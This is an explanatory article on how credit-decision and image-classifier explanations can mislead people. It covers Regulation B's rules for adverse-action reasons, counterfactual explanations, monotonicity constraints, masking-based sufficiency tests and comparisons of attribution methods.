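The duty to give reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Section 1002.9(b)(2), which BankersOnline reproduces, requires reasons that are specific and "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Adverse action means a refusal or another unfavourable decision. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing credit score. It must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that the lender may instead leave the reasons out and tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

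The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. This applies even if the applicant may not see how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to her credit. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so a lawful notice can name a feature without indicating whether its value was too high or too low.

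The law's original aim was more ambitious, according to the legislative history quoted by Barocas and colleagues: rejected applicants should learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". An applicant who is given the name of a feature knows where the problem is, but to work out how to fix it, she has to assume whether raising or lowering that feature would help.

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare an applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the cut-off or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the principal reasons. The table shows an invented applicant with 55 points at a lender that requires 65.

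| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 33 | 3 | 42 | 12 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 19 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 14 | none | 18 | 3 |

The main reason for denial is length of employment under one method and income under the other. Neither method searches for a change that would lead to approval. The shortfall in points also doesn't show whether more or less time in a job would help, because a lender could give the same 10 points for one year as for six.

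The regulation accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. A boosted-tree model has no separate score for each factor, so a lender might use attribution scores with borderline approvals as the baseline. The sign of a factor's attribution score still would not show whether the applicant should raise or lower that factor.

### The law in late 2026

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I* reported the CFPB's position that lenders must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes them hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on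 the regulation's sample reasons when they are inaccurate for the case.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to NCLC, a consumer law group, the CFPB did not question the documents' content in its withdrawal notice and left open whether it will reinstate some of them.

The CFPB's withdrawal of its circular did not change the regulation. The official interpretation still covers credit scoring systems and requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a denial and every factor that was a principal reason. Lenders therefore have no exemption for complex models, though the CFPB no longer has a circular that explicitly rules one out.

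The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The summary of the final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but does not mention denial notices. The amendments took effect on July 21, and two organisations challenged them in court in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

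An inaccurate reason for a credit denial can misdirect an applicant. In a case from July 2026, a bank rejected a mortgage applicant because it could not tell whether the applicant's income, though high enough, would continue. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised the bank not to give "insufficient income" as the reason, since this would be inaccurate under Regulation B, and suggested wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An applicant who read "insufficient income" might look for a better-paid temporary job, which would not address the bank's concern.

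### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is more precise than a principal reason because it gives the direction and amount of a change. Most methods look for the smallest change that would lead to approval, which depends on how they compare features. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders with different training data. One treats $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in a job and the other uses $10,000, so the lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

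Principal reasons justify a decision, so they should include a factor that weighed heavily against the applicant even if she cannot change it. Counterfactual explanations are meant to help her get a different decision next time, so they tend to cite features that are easy to change, and might omit something outside her control even if the rejection depended largely on it.

A correct counterfactual explanation guarantees approval only for the exact feature values it specifies, and only if nothing else about the applicant changes and the lender still uses the same model. Barocas and colleagues point out that people often change a feature gradually, and may fall short of the target or overshoot it. The explanation does not guarantee approval at any of these other values.

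### Three applicants

Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that rates people with two to four years in their current job as good candidates for credit, but not people with five years or more. The table gives invented estimates of the chance of repayment for such a model, with all other features fixed. The lender grants the full loan if the estimate is above 0.50 and offers a smaller loan if it is between 0.45 and 0.50.

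| Years in current job | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | Smaller loan |
| 1 | 0.44 | Rejection |
| 2 | 0.56 | Full loan |
| 3 | 0.60 | Full loan |
| 4 | 0.55 | Full loan |
| 5 | 0.43 | Rejection |
| 6 | 0.42 | Rejection |

Maya has been in her job for six months. The lender offers her the smaller loan and explains that she would have got the full loan with two years in the job. She declines and waits, but after another six months she needs the money and applies again. Although she is closer to the two-year target, her estimate has fallen to 0.44, so she gets nothing. With a monotone model, she would still have had no guarantee of the full loan, but she would have kept the offer of the smaller one.

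A lender rejects Joel, who has been in his job for one year, and tells him that two years would have been enough. This explanation is true, but Joel wrongly assumes that a longer time would be at least as good. When he applies again after five years in the job, the lender rejects him, although it would have approved him at two, three or four years.

Rosa has been in her job for six years, and her notice lists only "length of employment". She will probably think that six years is too short and stay. An applicant with one year in the job could receive the same notice, and for that applicant staying would be right. Even if Rosa knew that six years was too long, she could not go back to four, because her time in the job can only grow, or drop to zero if she leaves. She would have to change jobs and then wait two years, and the loan might not be worth that.

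### Constraining the model

A monotonicity constraint would prevent all three problems. Suppose the lender requires that the estimate never fall as time in the job increases, and suppose the data contain equally many applicants at each length of employment in the table. The monotone estimates closest to the original ones, measured by squared error, are 0.455 below two years and 0.512 from two years on. Maya then keeps the smaller loan, and Joel and Rosa get the full one. A notice listing "length of employment" could only mean that the applicant had not been in the job long enough, although she would have to know about the constraint to be sure.

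The constraint can also lead the lender to deny applicants a loan. If the data contain twice as many people at five years and at six years as at each other length of employment, the constrained estimate for two years or more drops to 0.487. Nobody gets the full loan any more, including applicants with two to four years in the job, 55% to 60% of whom would have repaid if the original estimates were accurate. The lender has to decide whether the fall in repayment after four years is noise or a real pattern before it can know whether the constraint improves the model.

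For some features, there is little dispute about which direction of change should help an applicant. Barocas and colleagues think it unrealistic that a lender's model would ever be allowed to reward a lower income. They consider length of employment less clear, because the feature's name does not suggest an obvious direction for improvement.

FICO describes monotonicity as essential for models in regulated lending. It sells credit scores and lending software, so it has a commercial interest in presenting its models as trustworthy. It says banks often have to show a regulator that a model responds reasonably to changes in its inputs. For instance, the credit score should improve when a borrower pays off a larger share of the balance owed. Scorecards make this easy to demonstrate, because anyone who sees the card can check how many points each value earns.

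For neural networks, FICO restricts each hidden unit to a relationship between at most two inputs, so that analysts can inspect it for bias and implausible behaviour. It then adds constraints during training to make the output monotone. It rejects training many ordinary networks and searching for a monotone one, because this takes a lot of computation and may find none. The second reason is consistent with tests by Sharma and Wehrheim, who found monotonicity violations in nearly all unconstrained models.

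FICO also claims that its neural networks can match or beat the best scorecards and can be developed up to 40 times faster, but it gives no data. Its claim that constrained training guarantees the best-fitting model is doubtful, because gradient descent on a neural network can settle on a solution that isn't the best. The account shows only what FICO says it does with its own models, and lenders may not do the same.

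### Ranges and safety margins

A lender that keeps an unconstrained model could give a range, such as "two to four years in your current job", instead of a single target. Regulation B does not prevent this, since the official interpretation only says that lenders need not explain how a factor counted. Joel would know not to wait too long, and Rosa would know that six years is too many. The range would not help Maya, because it does not show that her estimate will fall before it rises.

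A range is correct only if every value in it leads to approval. If the model is monotone in the feature, the lender has to check only the lower end, and the range has no upper end. Otherwise, the lender must check the whole range. This is easy for one feature of a tree model, because the output changes only at a limited number of thresholds. If the lender gives ranges for several features, it must also check combinations of their values, which may require a solver like those used for logical explanations.

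Another option is to keep a single target but choose one that allows for error. Let $x$ be the applicant's current input, $x'$ the target and $\tau$ the cut-off for approval. The search is then

$$\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x' + \delta) > \tau \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of errors that the applicant might make. An ordinary counterfactual search requires approval only for $\delta = 0$.

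Suppose an applicant has just started a new job. She plans to reapply for credit after a certain length of employment, but is equally likely to do so at any time within one year of that target, or within two years in a second scenario. One lender approves applicants with two to five years of employment. The other uses a monotone model and approves everyone with at least two years. The table shows her chance of approval and how much a safety margin can help.

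| Target | Approval from 2 to 5 years, error up to 1 year | Approval from 2 to 5 years, error up to 2 years | Approval from 2 years on, error up to 1 year | Approval from 2 years on, error up to 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 years | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 years | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The closest counterfactual is two years, a poor target with either lender because any shortfall leads to a rejection. With the monotone model, the applicant can always allow for a larger possible error by aiming higher, though she will have to wait longer. With the other model, no target guarantees approval if she can miss it by up to two years in either direction. Her possible outcomes then span four years, but the lender approves only a three-year range, so her chance of approval cannot exceed 75%.

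Real applicants' errors are unlikely to be spread this evenly. Barocas and colleagues call for empirical research on what people do after receiving such explanations, for instance by following earlier applicants who eventually succeeded. A lender would need this kind of data to choose a realistic $\Delta$.

### What must not change

Suppose a lender advises an applicant to earn $5,000 more, and she finds a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender rejects her again. Barocas and colleagues use this example to show that an explanation can fail because it leaves out what must stay the same. She may not know that the lender considers length of employment. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, a smaller increase in income might have been enough, since her length of employment would have grown too.

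Even if a model is fully monotone, an applicant who makes the suggested change can still be rejected if another feature gets worse. For example, such a model might approve only applicants who have both a high income and a long time in their job. An applicant with a long time in her job and a low income needs a higher income, but if she gets it by changing jobs, the lender will still reject her. An explanation that lists only the values she needs to change can't guarantee her approval, because it leaves out the value she needs to keep.

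Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove a general result of this kind. No method can meet all of these conditions for every classifier and every input:

- It always returns an explanation.
- The explanation contains only values that differ from the original input.
- Every input with these new values receives a different decision, whatever its other values are.

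They find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods meet a weaker version of the last condition, which guarantees a different decision only if all other values stay the same.

The lender can get around the result by also listing values that the applicant already has. "A high income and a long time in your job" is a sufficient set for approval, which means that these values guarantee approval even if her other features change. If the model is fully monotone, each value in the set is also a minimum, because raising it cannot undo the approval. For a feature such as debt, where less is better, the value is a maximum.

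This explanation would protect applicants from both overshooting and changing something they should have left alone, but it may be too long to be useful. In El Harzli and colleagues' loan-default experiments, sufficient sets contained nearly all of the features. The CFPB's official interpretation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender could shorten the list by naming only the features likely to change when an applicant follows its advice, such as length of employment when it recommends a higher income, but it would then have to guess how the applicant will follow the advice.

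Lenders also retrain their models, so the target may have changed by the time an applicant reaches it. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must honour. This would protect an applicant who reached the original target after the model changed, but it would not clearly protect Joel, who went past the target, unless the promise covered a range.

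### Contesting the decision

An applicant may also believe the decision was wrong and try to have it overturned. Freiesleben and colleagues call this contestability, as opposed to recourse, in which she accepts the decision and changes her features. They ask whether she can use an explanation as evidence if it contradicts her expectation that the model is monotone.

One example comes from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. A decision tree trained with no depth limit rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 in credit, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, meaning that asking for more raised the estimated creditworthiness. The applicant might reasonably object that a larger loan should be harder to get.

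If she is right that the true chance of repayment never rises with the amount, the lender must be wrong to reject her at 1,344 or wrong to approve her at 1,382, but this does not show which. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50. If her true chance of repayment is 0.60 at 1,344 and 0.59 at 1,382, the rejection is a mistake. If the chances are 0.45 and 0.44, the rejection is correct and the mistake is the approval at 1,382, which does not affect her.

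A LIME weight alone is weaker evidence, because it describes estimates and not decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what can be inferred from it. Let $w_k$ be the weight of feature $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the values of this feature that LIME samples near the applicant. Suppose that the true probability is monotone in the feature, that the weight has the opposite sign, and that LIME samples the features independently within a limited neighbourhood. If the mean squared error of LIME's linear fit is below

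$$\mathrm{Var}(w_k \pi_k) = w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi_k),$$

then the model's estimate is wrong for at least one input in the neighbourhood.

The proof first assumes that all the nearby estimates are correct. They would then rise with the feature, as the true probability does, while LIME's line falls. The closest function to a falling line that never falls itself is flat, and its mean squared distance from the line is this variance, so the fit's error could not be smaller. The condition excludes cases in which the weight has the wrong sign only because the linear fit is poor.

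Freiesleben and colleagues also show that the estimates can be wrong while every nearby decision is right. In their example, the true chance of repayment equals a feature $x$ between 0 and 1. The model's estimate is $2x$ below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ from 0.5 up, and the cut-off is 0.5. For an applicant at $x = 0.6$, LIME returns a weight of −2 with a perfect fit. The model's estimate at $x = 0.55$ is 0.9, but the true chance is 0.55. Even so, both the estimate and the true chance are above the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7, so the lender is right to approve everyone in this range.

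At $x = 0.8$ the weight is also −2, but the estimate is 0.4, so the lender wrongly rejects an applicant whose true chance is 0.8. The same weight can therefore occur with a correct or an incorrect decision.

A rejection can also be correct even when the weight has the wrong sign. If a model returns $0.5 - x$ for $x$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the true chance is again $x$, LIME's weight is −1, but the lender is right to reject everyone in that range.

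All of this assumes that the applicant's expectation is correct. If the true relationship is not monotone, a weight with an unexpected sign may not indicate an error. Suppose people with more than four years in their job really repay less often than those with two to four, perhaps because more of them are close to retirement. Rosa's rejection would then be correct by the lender's own standard. She might still object to the standard, but the explanation would not help her show that the model was inaccurate.

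The German Credit tree's overall error rates are stronger grounds for suspicion than its LIME weight. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree overfit on purpose, and its accuracy on test data was 68%, lower than the 70% it would have achieved by approving everyone. It rejected 26.4% of the test applicants with good credit, or 37 people. It rejected about 70 applicants in total, so more than half of them had good credit. This is a serious problem for the lender, but the error rates don't identify which rejections were wrong.

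Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that concern the applicant's own case:

- Other models that the lender could equally well have chosen may disagree about her. If 70 of 100 such models reject her and 30 approve her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.
- The lender may have used incorrect data, and the corrected data may lead to a different decision.
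- The applicant may have relevant information that the model did not consider.

The lender could have denied Rosa's loan because of incorrect data. If she had changed employers three years ago and the lender's records still showed six years, correcting the error would raise her estimate from 0.42 to 0.60 and get her the loan. But a notice that listed only "length of employment" would give her little reason to report a shorter period, because she would expect it to count against her.

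Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting applicants see the data a lender used about them and query the model with other values. Rosa could then enter three years and see that the lender would approve her. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders may resist such tools, because applicants could reconstruct the model with enough queries.

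## Masking tests: revealing an input piece by piece

Kelly and Chockler gave a photograph of a ladybug to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which labelled it "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small part of the photograph, with the rest masked, was enough to get the same label. But when they revealed a handful more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. With all the pixels revealed, it was "ladybug" again. The number of extra pixels is given as 10 in the figure caption and 20 in the text, out of about 50,000 in the image.

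The example violates set monotonicity, the property that once the revealed features are enough to produce the original prediction, revealing more never changes that prediction. A viewer who sees that a small patch is enough for the model to predict "ladybug" will probably assume that the patch and its surroundings are enough too.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler describe masking as an intervention in a simple causal model. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a masking value replaces it. The output is 1 if the classifier gives the resulting image the same class as the original. They then define several kinds of explanation, each of which has to be minimal:

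- A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that gives the original class when all other pixels are masked.
- A multi-context sufficient explanation gives the original class in every one of a chosen collection of contexts, such as all the ways of masking some of the other pixels.
- A necessary explanation is a set of pixels whose masking changes the class when all other pixels are visible.
- A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

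For a classifier with set monotonicity, a set that is sufficient when everything else is masked would also be sufficient under every partial masking. For other classifiers, one would have to test each partial masking separately, and even 100 pixels outside the set give about $10^{30}$ partial maskings.

### Monotone in every feature, but not in sets

As with the points system in the first section, a fully monotone classifier can lack set monotonicity. Suppose a classifier adds up three features and returns "pass" if the sum is at least 2.5. Raising any feature raises the sum, so the classifier is fully monotone. The input is (3, −1, 1), and a masked feature counts as 0.

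| Revealed features | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fail |
| 1 | 3 | Pass |
| 2 | −1 | Fail |
| 3 | 1 | Fail |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | Fail |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | Pass |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | Fail |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | Pass |

Feature 1 alone passes the test, features 1 and 2 together fail, and all three together pass, as with the ladybug. Features 1 and 2 fail because feature 2's value is below its baseline. Revealing feature 2 lowers its value from 0 to −1, and a monotone classifier can return a lower class when a value falls.

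The same input shows that a sufficient and a necessary explanation can have nothing in common. Feature 1 is sufficient, but feature 3 is necessary because masking it alone lowers the sum to 2. Feature 3 therefore cannot safely be masked, even though feature 1 is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler prove that under set monotonicity, every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every necessary one, by the same argument used to show that every abductive explanation overlaps with every contrastive one.

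A complete explanation can also stop passing when more features are revealed. Feature 1 is a complete explanation because it passes on its own and the input fails without it, but features 1 and 2 fail together.

{1, 3} is the smallest set that passes no matter how one masks the others, with a sum of 4 or 3. It contains the sufficient explanation {1}, and a multi-context explanation always contains a sufficient one if its contexts include the fully masked input. A lemma in Kelly and Chockler's paper reverses this inclusion, which appears to be a mistake, since {1, 3} is not a subset of {1}.

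### Choosing the baseline

A different baseline can restore set monotonicity. Suppose each feature can range from −2 to 5 and a masked feature takes the value −2. Revealing a feature can then only raise its value or leave it unchanged, so revealing more features can never lower the class that a fully monotone classifier assigns. In the example, feature 1 alone now gives a sum of −1, features 1 and 2 give 0, features 1 and 3 give 2, and only all three together pass.

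With this baseline, the masking test is as strong as the test for an abductive explanation, for the same reason that findAXp only needs to test the extremes.

A baseline of the lowest values is useless for explaining why an input is in the lower class. The fully masked input is already in that class, so the empty set counts as a sufficient explanation and set monotonicity holds trivially. Explaining such an input requires a baseline of the highest values instead. Neither baseline helps with photographs, because an image classifier is not monotone in brightness. Even if the masked pixels are black, their lowest value, revealing a brighter pixel can push the output either way.

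For any classifier, adding features to an abductive explanation gives another abductive explanation. Fixing one more feature only removes some of the inputs that the guarantee covers, and the rest still have the right class. The ladybug patch is not an abductive explanation, because the guarantee would have to cover the image that ResNet50 labels "eft". Kelly and Chockler prove that a multi-context explanation is the same as an abductive one if its contexts include all possible inputs.

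The smallest sufficient set for (3, −1, 1) therefore depends on what may happen to the other features:

| Values allowed for the other features | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| All masked at 0 | {1} |
| Each either masked at 0 or at its actual value | {1, 3} |
| Anything from −2 to 5 | {1, 2, 3} |

### Searching with queries alone

Deciding whether a set of pixels is an explanation of any of these kinds is co-NP-complete, according to Kelly and Chockler. They therefore use an approximate search that only queries the classifier:

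1. Their tool ReX ranks the pixels by an estimate of their causal influence on the class.
2. The search starts with two images, one fully masked and one fully visible. It goes through the ranking, revealing each pixel in the first image and masking it in the second.
3. It stops when the first image has the original class, with at least a chosen share $\delta$ of the original confidence, and the second image has a different class.

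A second procedure then adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. It adds pixels with little influence on the class if the confidence is too high and pixels with more influence if it is too low.

The search works for classifiers without set monotonicity, as Kelly and Chockler emphasise. But its stopping rule checks only two images, one showing only the chosen pixels and one showing all the others. It could therefore accept a set even if revealing a few more pixels would change the classification, just as feature 1 is complete in the example above.

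They ran the search on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t with three image datasets, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet. It took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and 16 for Swin_t. On average, a sufficient set covered about 4% of the image with the ReX ranking and about 14% with a ranking from LIME. With Grad-CAM, which ranks regions using gradients inside the network, it covered about 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on Swin_t. Matching the original confidence required more than half the image with all three rankings.

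Confidence can also fall as pixels are added, even if the class stays the same. ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set of pixels gives the same label with a confidence of 0.04, while a complete explanation gives 0.757, more than the whole photograph. Adding the adjustment pixels lowers this to 0.6, although ResNet50 also labels those pixels "washbasin" when they are shown alone. Two groups of pixels that each support a class can therefore give less confidence together than one of them gives alone.

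Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example proves that an ordinary image classifier can violate set monotonicity. It does not show how often this happens, because they do not report how many images produce a violation.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers also use masking to judge attributions. They rank the features by attribution, reveal or mask them in that order, and record the model's output after each step. Let $p(S)$ be the probability of the original class when only the features in $S$ are visible, and let $S_i$ be the $i$ highest-ranked of $d$ features. The areas under the two curves are

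$$A_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p(S_i), \qquad A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p(\text{all features except } S_i).$$

A good ranking has a large area under the insertion curve, because adding its top features quickly restores the prediction, and a small area under the deletion curve, because removing them quickly destroys it.

Even the definition of the deletion curve varies. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, remove the most important features first, as in the formula above. Møller and colleagues' formula removes the least important first and measures how much the output changes. This version contains the same information as the insertion curve if both use the same mask, because removing the lowest-ranked features leaves the highest-ranked ones visible.

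Neither area is a good test of set monotonicity. If the probability of "ladybug" collapsed for 500 consecutive steps out of 50,000 and then recovered, the insertion area would fall by at most 0.01. Many evaluations also reveal features in larger batches to save time, so they could miss a reversal that lasts only 10 or 20 pixels.

The areas also depend on the mask. Møller and colleagues compared masks on a ConvNeXt image classifier, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Their own method, Ra-NEM, scored 0.466 when masked pixels were set to zero and 0.261 when they were blurred. RISE, which masks random parts of the image, scored 0.267 and 0.198, and integrated gradients scored 0.191 and 0.160. The three methods ranked in the same order with both masks, and also when random noise replaced the pixels, but the gaps between them varied.

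### One ranking for every size

Møller and colleagues argue that a single map of relative importance implicitly assumes that the best subset of each size contains the best subset of the size below. Without this nesting, the top one, top two and so on in a single ranking cannot all be the best subsets of their sizes.

If the best subsets of each size are nested, maximising the insertion area finds them. Each term in the sum is at most the value of the best subset of that size. A ranking that follows the nested subsets reaches this limit at every size, so no other ranking can have a larger area. Without nesting, no ranking can reach the limit at every size, and the one with the largest area trades off value at some sizes against value at others.

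An image might have three parts. Part 1 is fairly informative by itself, while parts 2 and 3 are halves of a shape that the model recognises only when both are visible.

| Visible parts | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 or 3 alone | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

The best single part is part 1, but the best pair is parts 2 and 3, so the best subsets are not nested. Parts 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so there are only three rankings to compare.

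| Ranking | Insertion values | Insertion area | Deletion values | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.70 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 0.67 | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 0.37 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.1, 0.6, 1 | 0.57 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.23 |

The ranking 1, 2, 3 has the largest insertion area. A reader who takes its top two parts gets a probability of 0.6 and has no reason to suspect that another pair gives 0.9. The ranking 2, 1, 3 has the best deletion area, and 1, 2, 3 has the best difference between the two areas. None of these scores selects a ranking whose top two parts are the best pair. Choosing the best set of each size separately would give an insertion area of 0.80.

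Shapley values give the same misleading ranking. With the masked image as the baseline, part 1 gets 0.37 and parts 2 and 3 get 0.32 each. These are correct averages over all orders of revealing the parts, but they are not meant to identify the best pair.

The example satisfies set monotonicity if "enough for the prediction" means reaching some fixed probability, because revealing another part never lowers the probability. By contrast, the sum of (3, −1, 1) and the points system in the first section have nested best subsets but violate set monotonicity. A test for one property therefore doesn't show whether the other holds.

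Møller and colleagues concede that nesting is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They still recommend optimising the area, arguing that the resulting ranking works reasonably well across sizes. Ra-NEM trains a neural network to produce such rankings. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet images, its average score over four classifiers was 0.494, compared with 0.423 for an earlier method of the same type and 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16.

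These results show that Ra-NEM finds rankings with large insertion areas and small deletion areas, but not that its top $n$ pixels are the best $n$. Someone would need to know that before cutting the map off at, say, the top 10%. Møller and colleagues point out that without nesting, a developer would have to report a different map for each size.

### Scores called "monotonicity"

The "monotonicity" scores for attributions have incompatible definitions. The AIX360 score from the first section checks whether the probability rises as one reveals the features with positive attributions from least to most important. Another score, monotonicity correlation, compares the attributions with the changes in the output when features are removed. Guo and colleagues use a version that correlates the total attribution of each removed set of features with the resulting change.

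The two scores can be at opposite extremes for the same attributions. In the three-part image, the Shapley values are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32. Revealing the parts from least to most important gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, which rise at every step, so the AIX360 score is a perfect 1. But removing part 1 from the full image lowers the probability by only 0.1, while removing part 2 or part 3 lowers it by 0.4. The part with the largest attribution has the smallest effect, so monotonicity correlation with single parts removed is −1, the worst possible value.

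Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, give another definition. It compares two inputs, one of which is at least as high as the other in every feature. If a set of features has a larger total attribution for the higher input, masking the set must also change the output more for that input. This requires more than a single prediction. In discussing their results, however, they describe adding the features of one input in order of importance and observing the probability, which is closer to the AIX360 score.

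The reported scores are 59.55% for LIME, 64.45% for SHAP, 73.70% for integrated gradients and 78.35% for DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. It is unclear which of the two descriptions these percentages match, so they cannot be compared with scores from other papers.

A yes-or-no score can also fail to distinguish between explanation methods. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 methods with four document-processing models. The AIX360-type score was 0 most of the time, because a single small dip anywhere in the curve fails the test. It hardly distinguished between the 13 methods and did not correlate with any other faithfulness measure. Saifullah and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for their setting. Monotonicity correlation separated the methods better, with occlusion and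 feature ablation clearly ahead, but it correlated only weakly with one other measure.

Guo and colleagues look for an attribution that is optimal for ten scores at once, including monotonicity correlation and both areas, to avoid the disagreement between scores. Their theorem assumes there is an attribution whose totals correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal, for every collection of feature sets. The three-part image has no such attribution. Removing part 3 has a larger effect than removing part 1 (0.4 against 0.1), so part 3 must have the larger attribution. But removing parts 1 and 2 has a larger effect than removing parts 2 and 3 (0.9 against 0.5). Since part 2 is in both pairs, part 1 would have to have a larger attribution than part 3.

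In practice, Guo and colleagues train a network to get as close as possible to the assumed optimum. They report the highest overall faithfulness across the ten scores on 12 tasks, and this result does not depend on the theorem. But for a model with interactions of this kind, the best result is still a compromise between scores that favour different attributions.

### Explaining Boolean formulas

With a real image classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* by Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) avoids this problem by using logical formulas, where one can compute which variables matter.

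In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks with 12 true/false inputs to predict the value of a formula with perfect accuracy. Each formula used only some of the inputs. The researchers then explained the network's output for every possible assignment of the inputs. Formulas built only from AND and OR are fully monotone, because changing an input from false to true never changes the output from true to false. XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, is not monotone in either input. Changing one input from false to true makes the output true if the other input is false, but makes it false if the other input is true.

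One test counts how often a method's top-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones. It includes a formula that joins two XORs with AND, $(x_1 \oplus x_2) \wedge (x_3 \oplus x_4)$. The methods include B-ReX, the paper's version of ReX for such data, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. They also include saliency, which uses the slope of the output, and input × gradient, which multiplies that slope by the feature's value.

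| Method | AND | OR | XOR | Two XORs joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99.2% | 98.6% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Shapley values | 88.0% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 6.8% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Saliency | 84.2% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 95.8% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 64.2% | 19.8% | 31.4% |

The table only partly supports Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' conclusion that all methods struggle with non-monotonic formulas. Shapley values do worse on XOR than on AND or OR, and worse still on the combined formula. B-ReX is perfect on plain XOR, and its score drops only on the combined formula, where saliency and DeepLIFT both beat it. DeepLIFT does slightly better on XOR than on OR, and saliency does better on the combined formula than on OR.

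Plain XOR may be easy for B-ReX because the correct answer never changes. Changing either variable always changes the output, so both are relevant under every assignment. In the combined formula, the relevant variables depend on the assignment. If the first XOR is false and the second is true, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can change the output on their own, but if both are true, any of the four variables can. If so, the difficulty of the combined formula comes from the interaction between its two parts as well as from the lack of monotonicity.

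Another test used randomly generated formulas, ten for each number of variables from three to ten. The correct score for a variable was its degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before changing this variable flips the output. For "true OR true", each variable gets 1/2, because changing it flips the output only after the other has become false. For "false OR false", each gets 1.

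The table shows how far each method's scores were from the correct ones for formulas with ten variables, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Method | Only AND and OR | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
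| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

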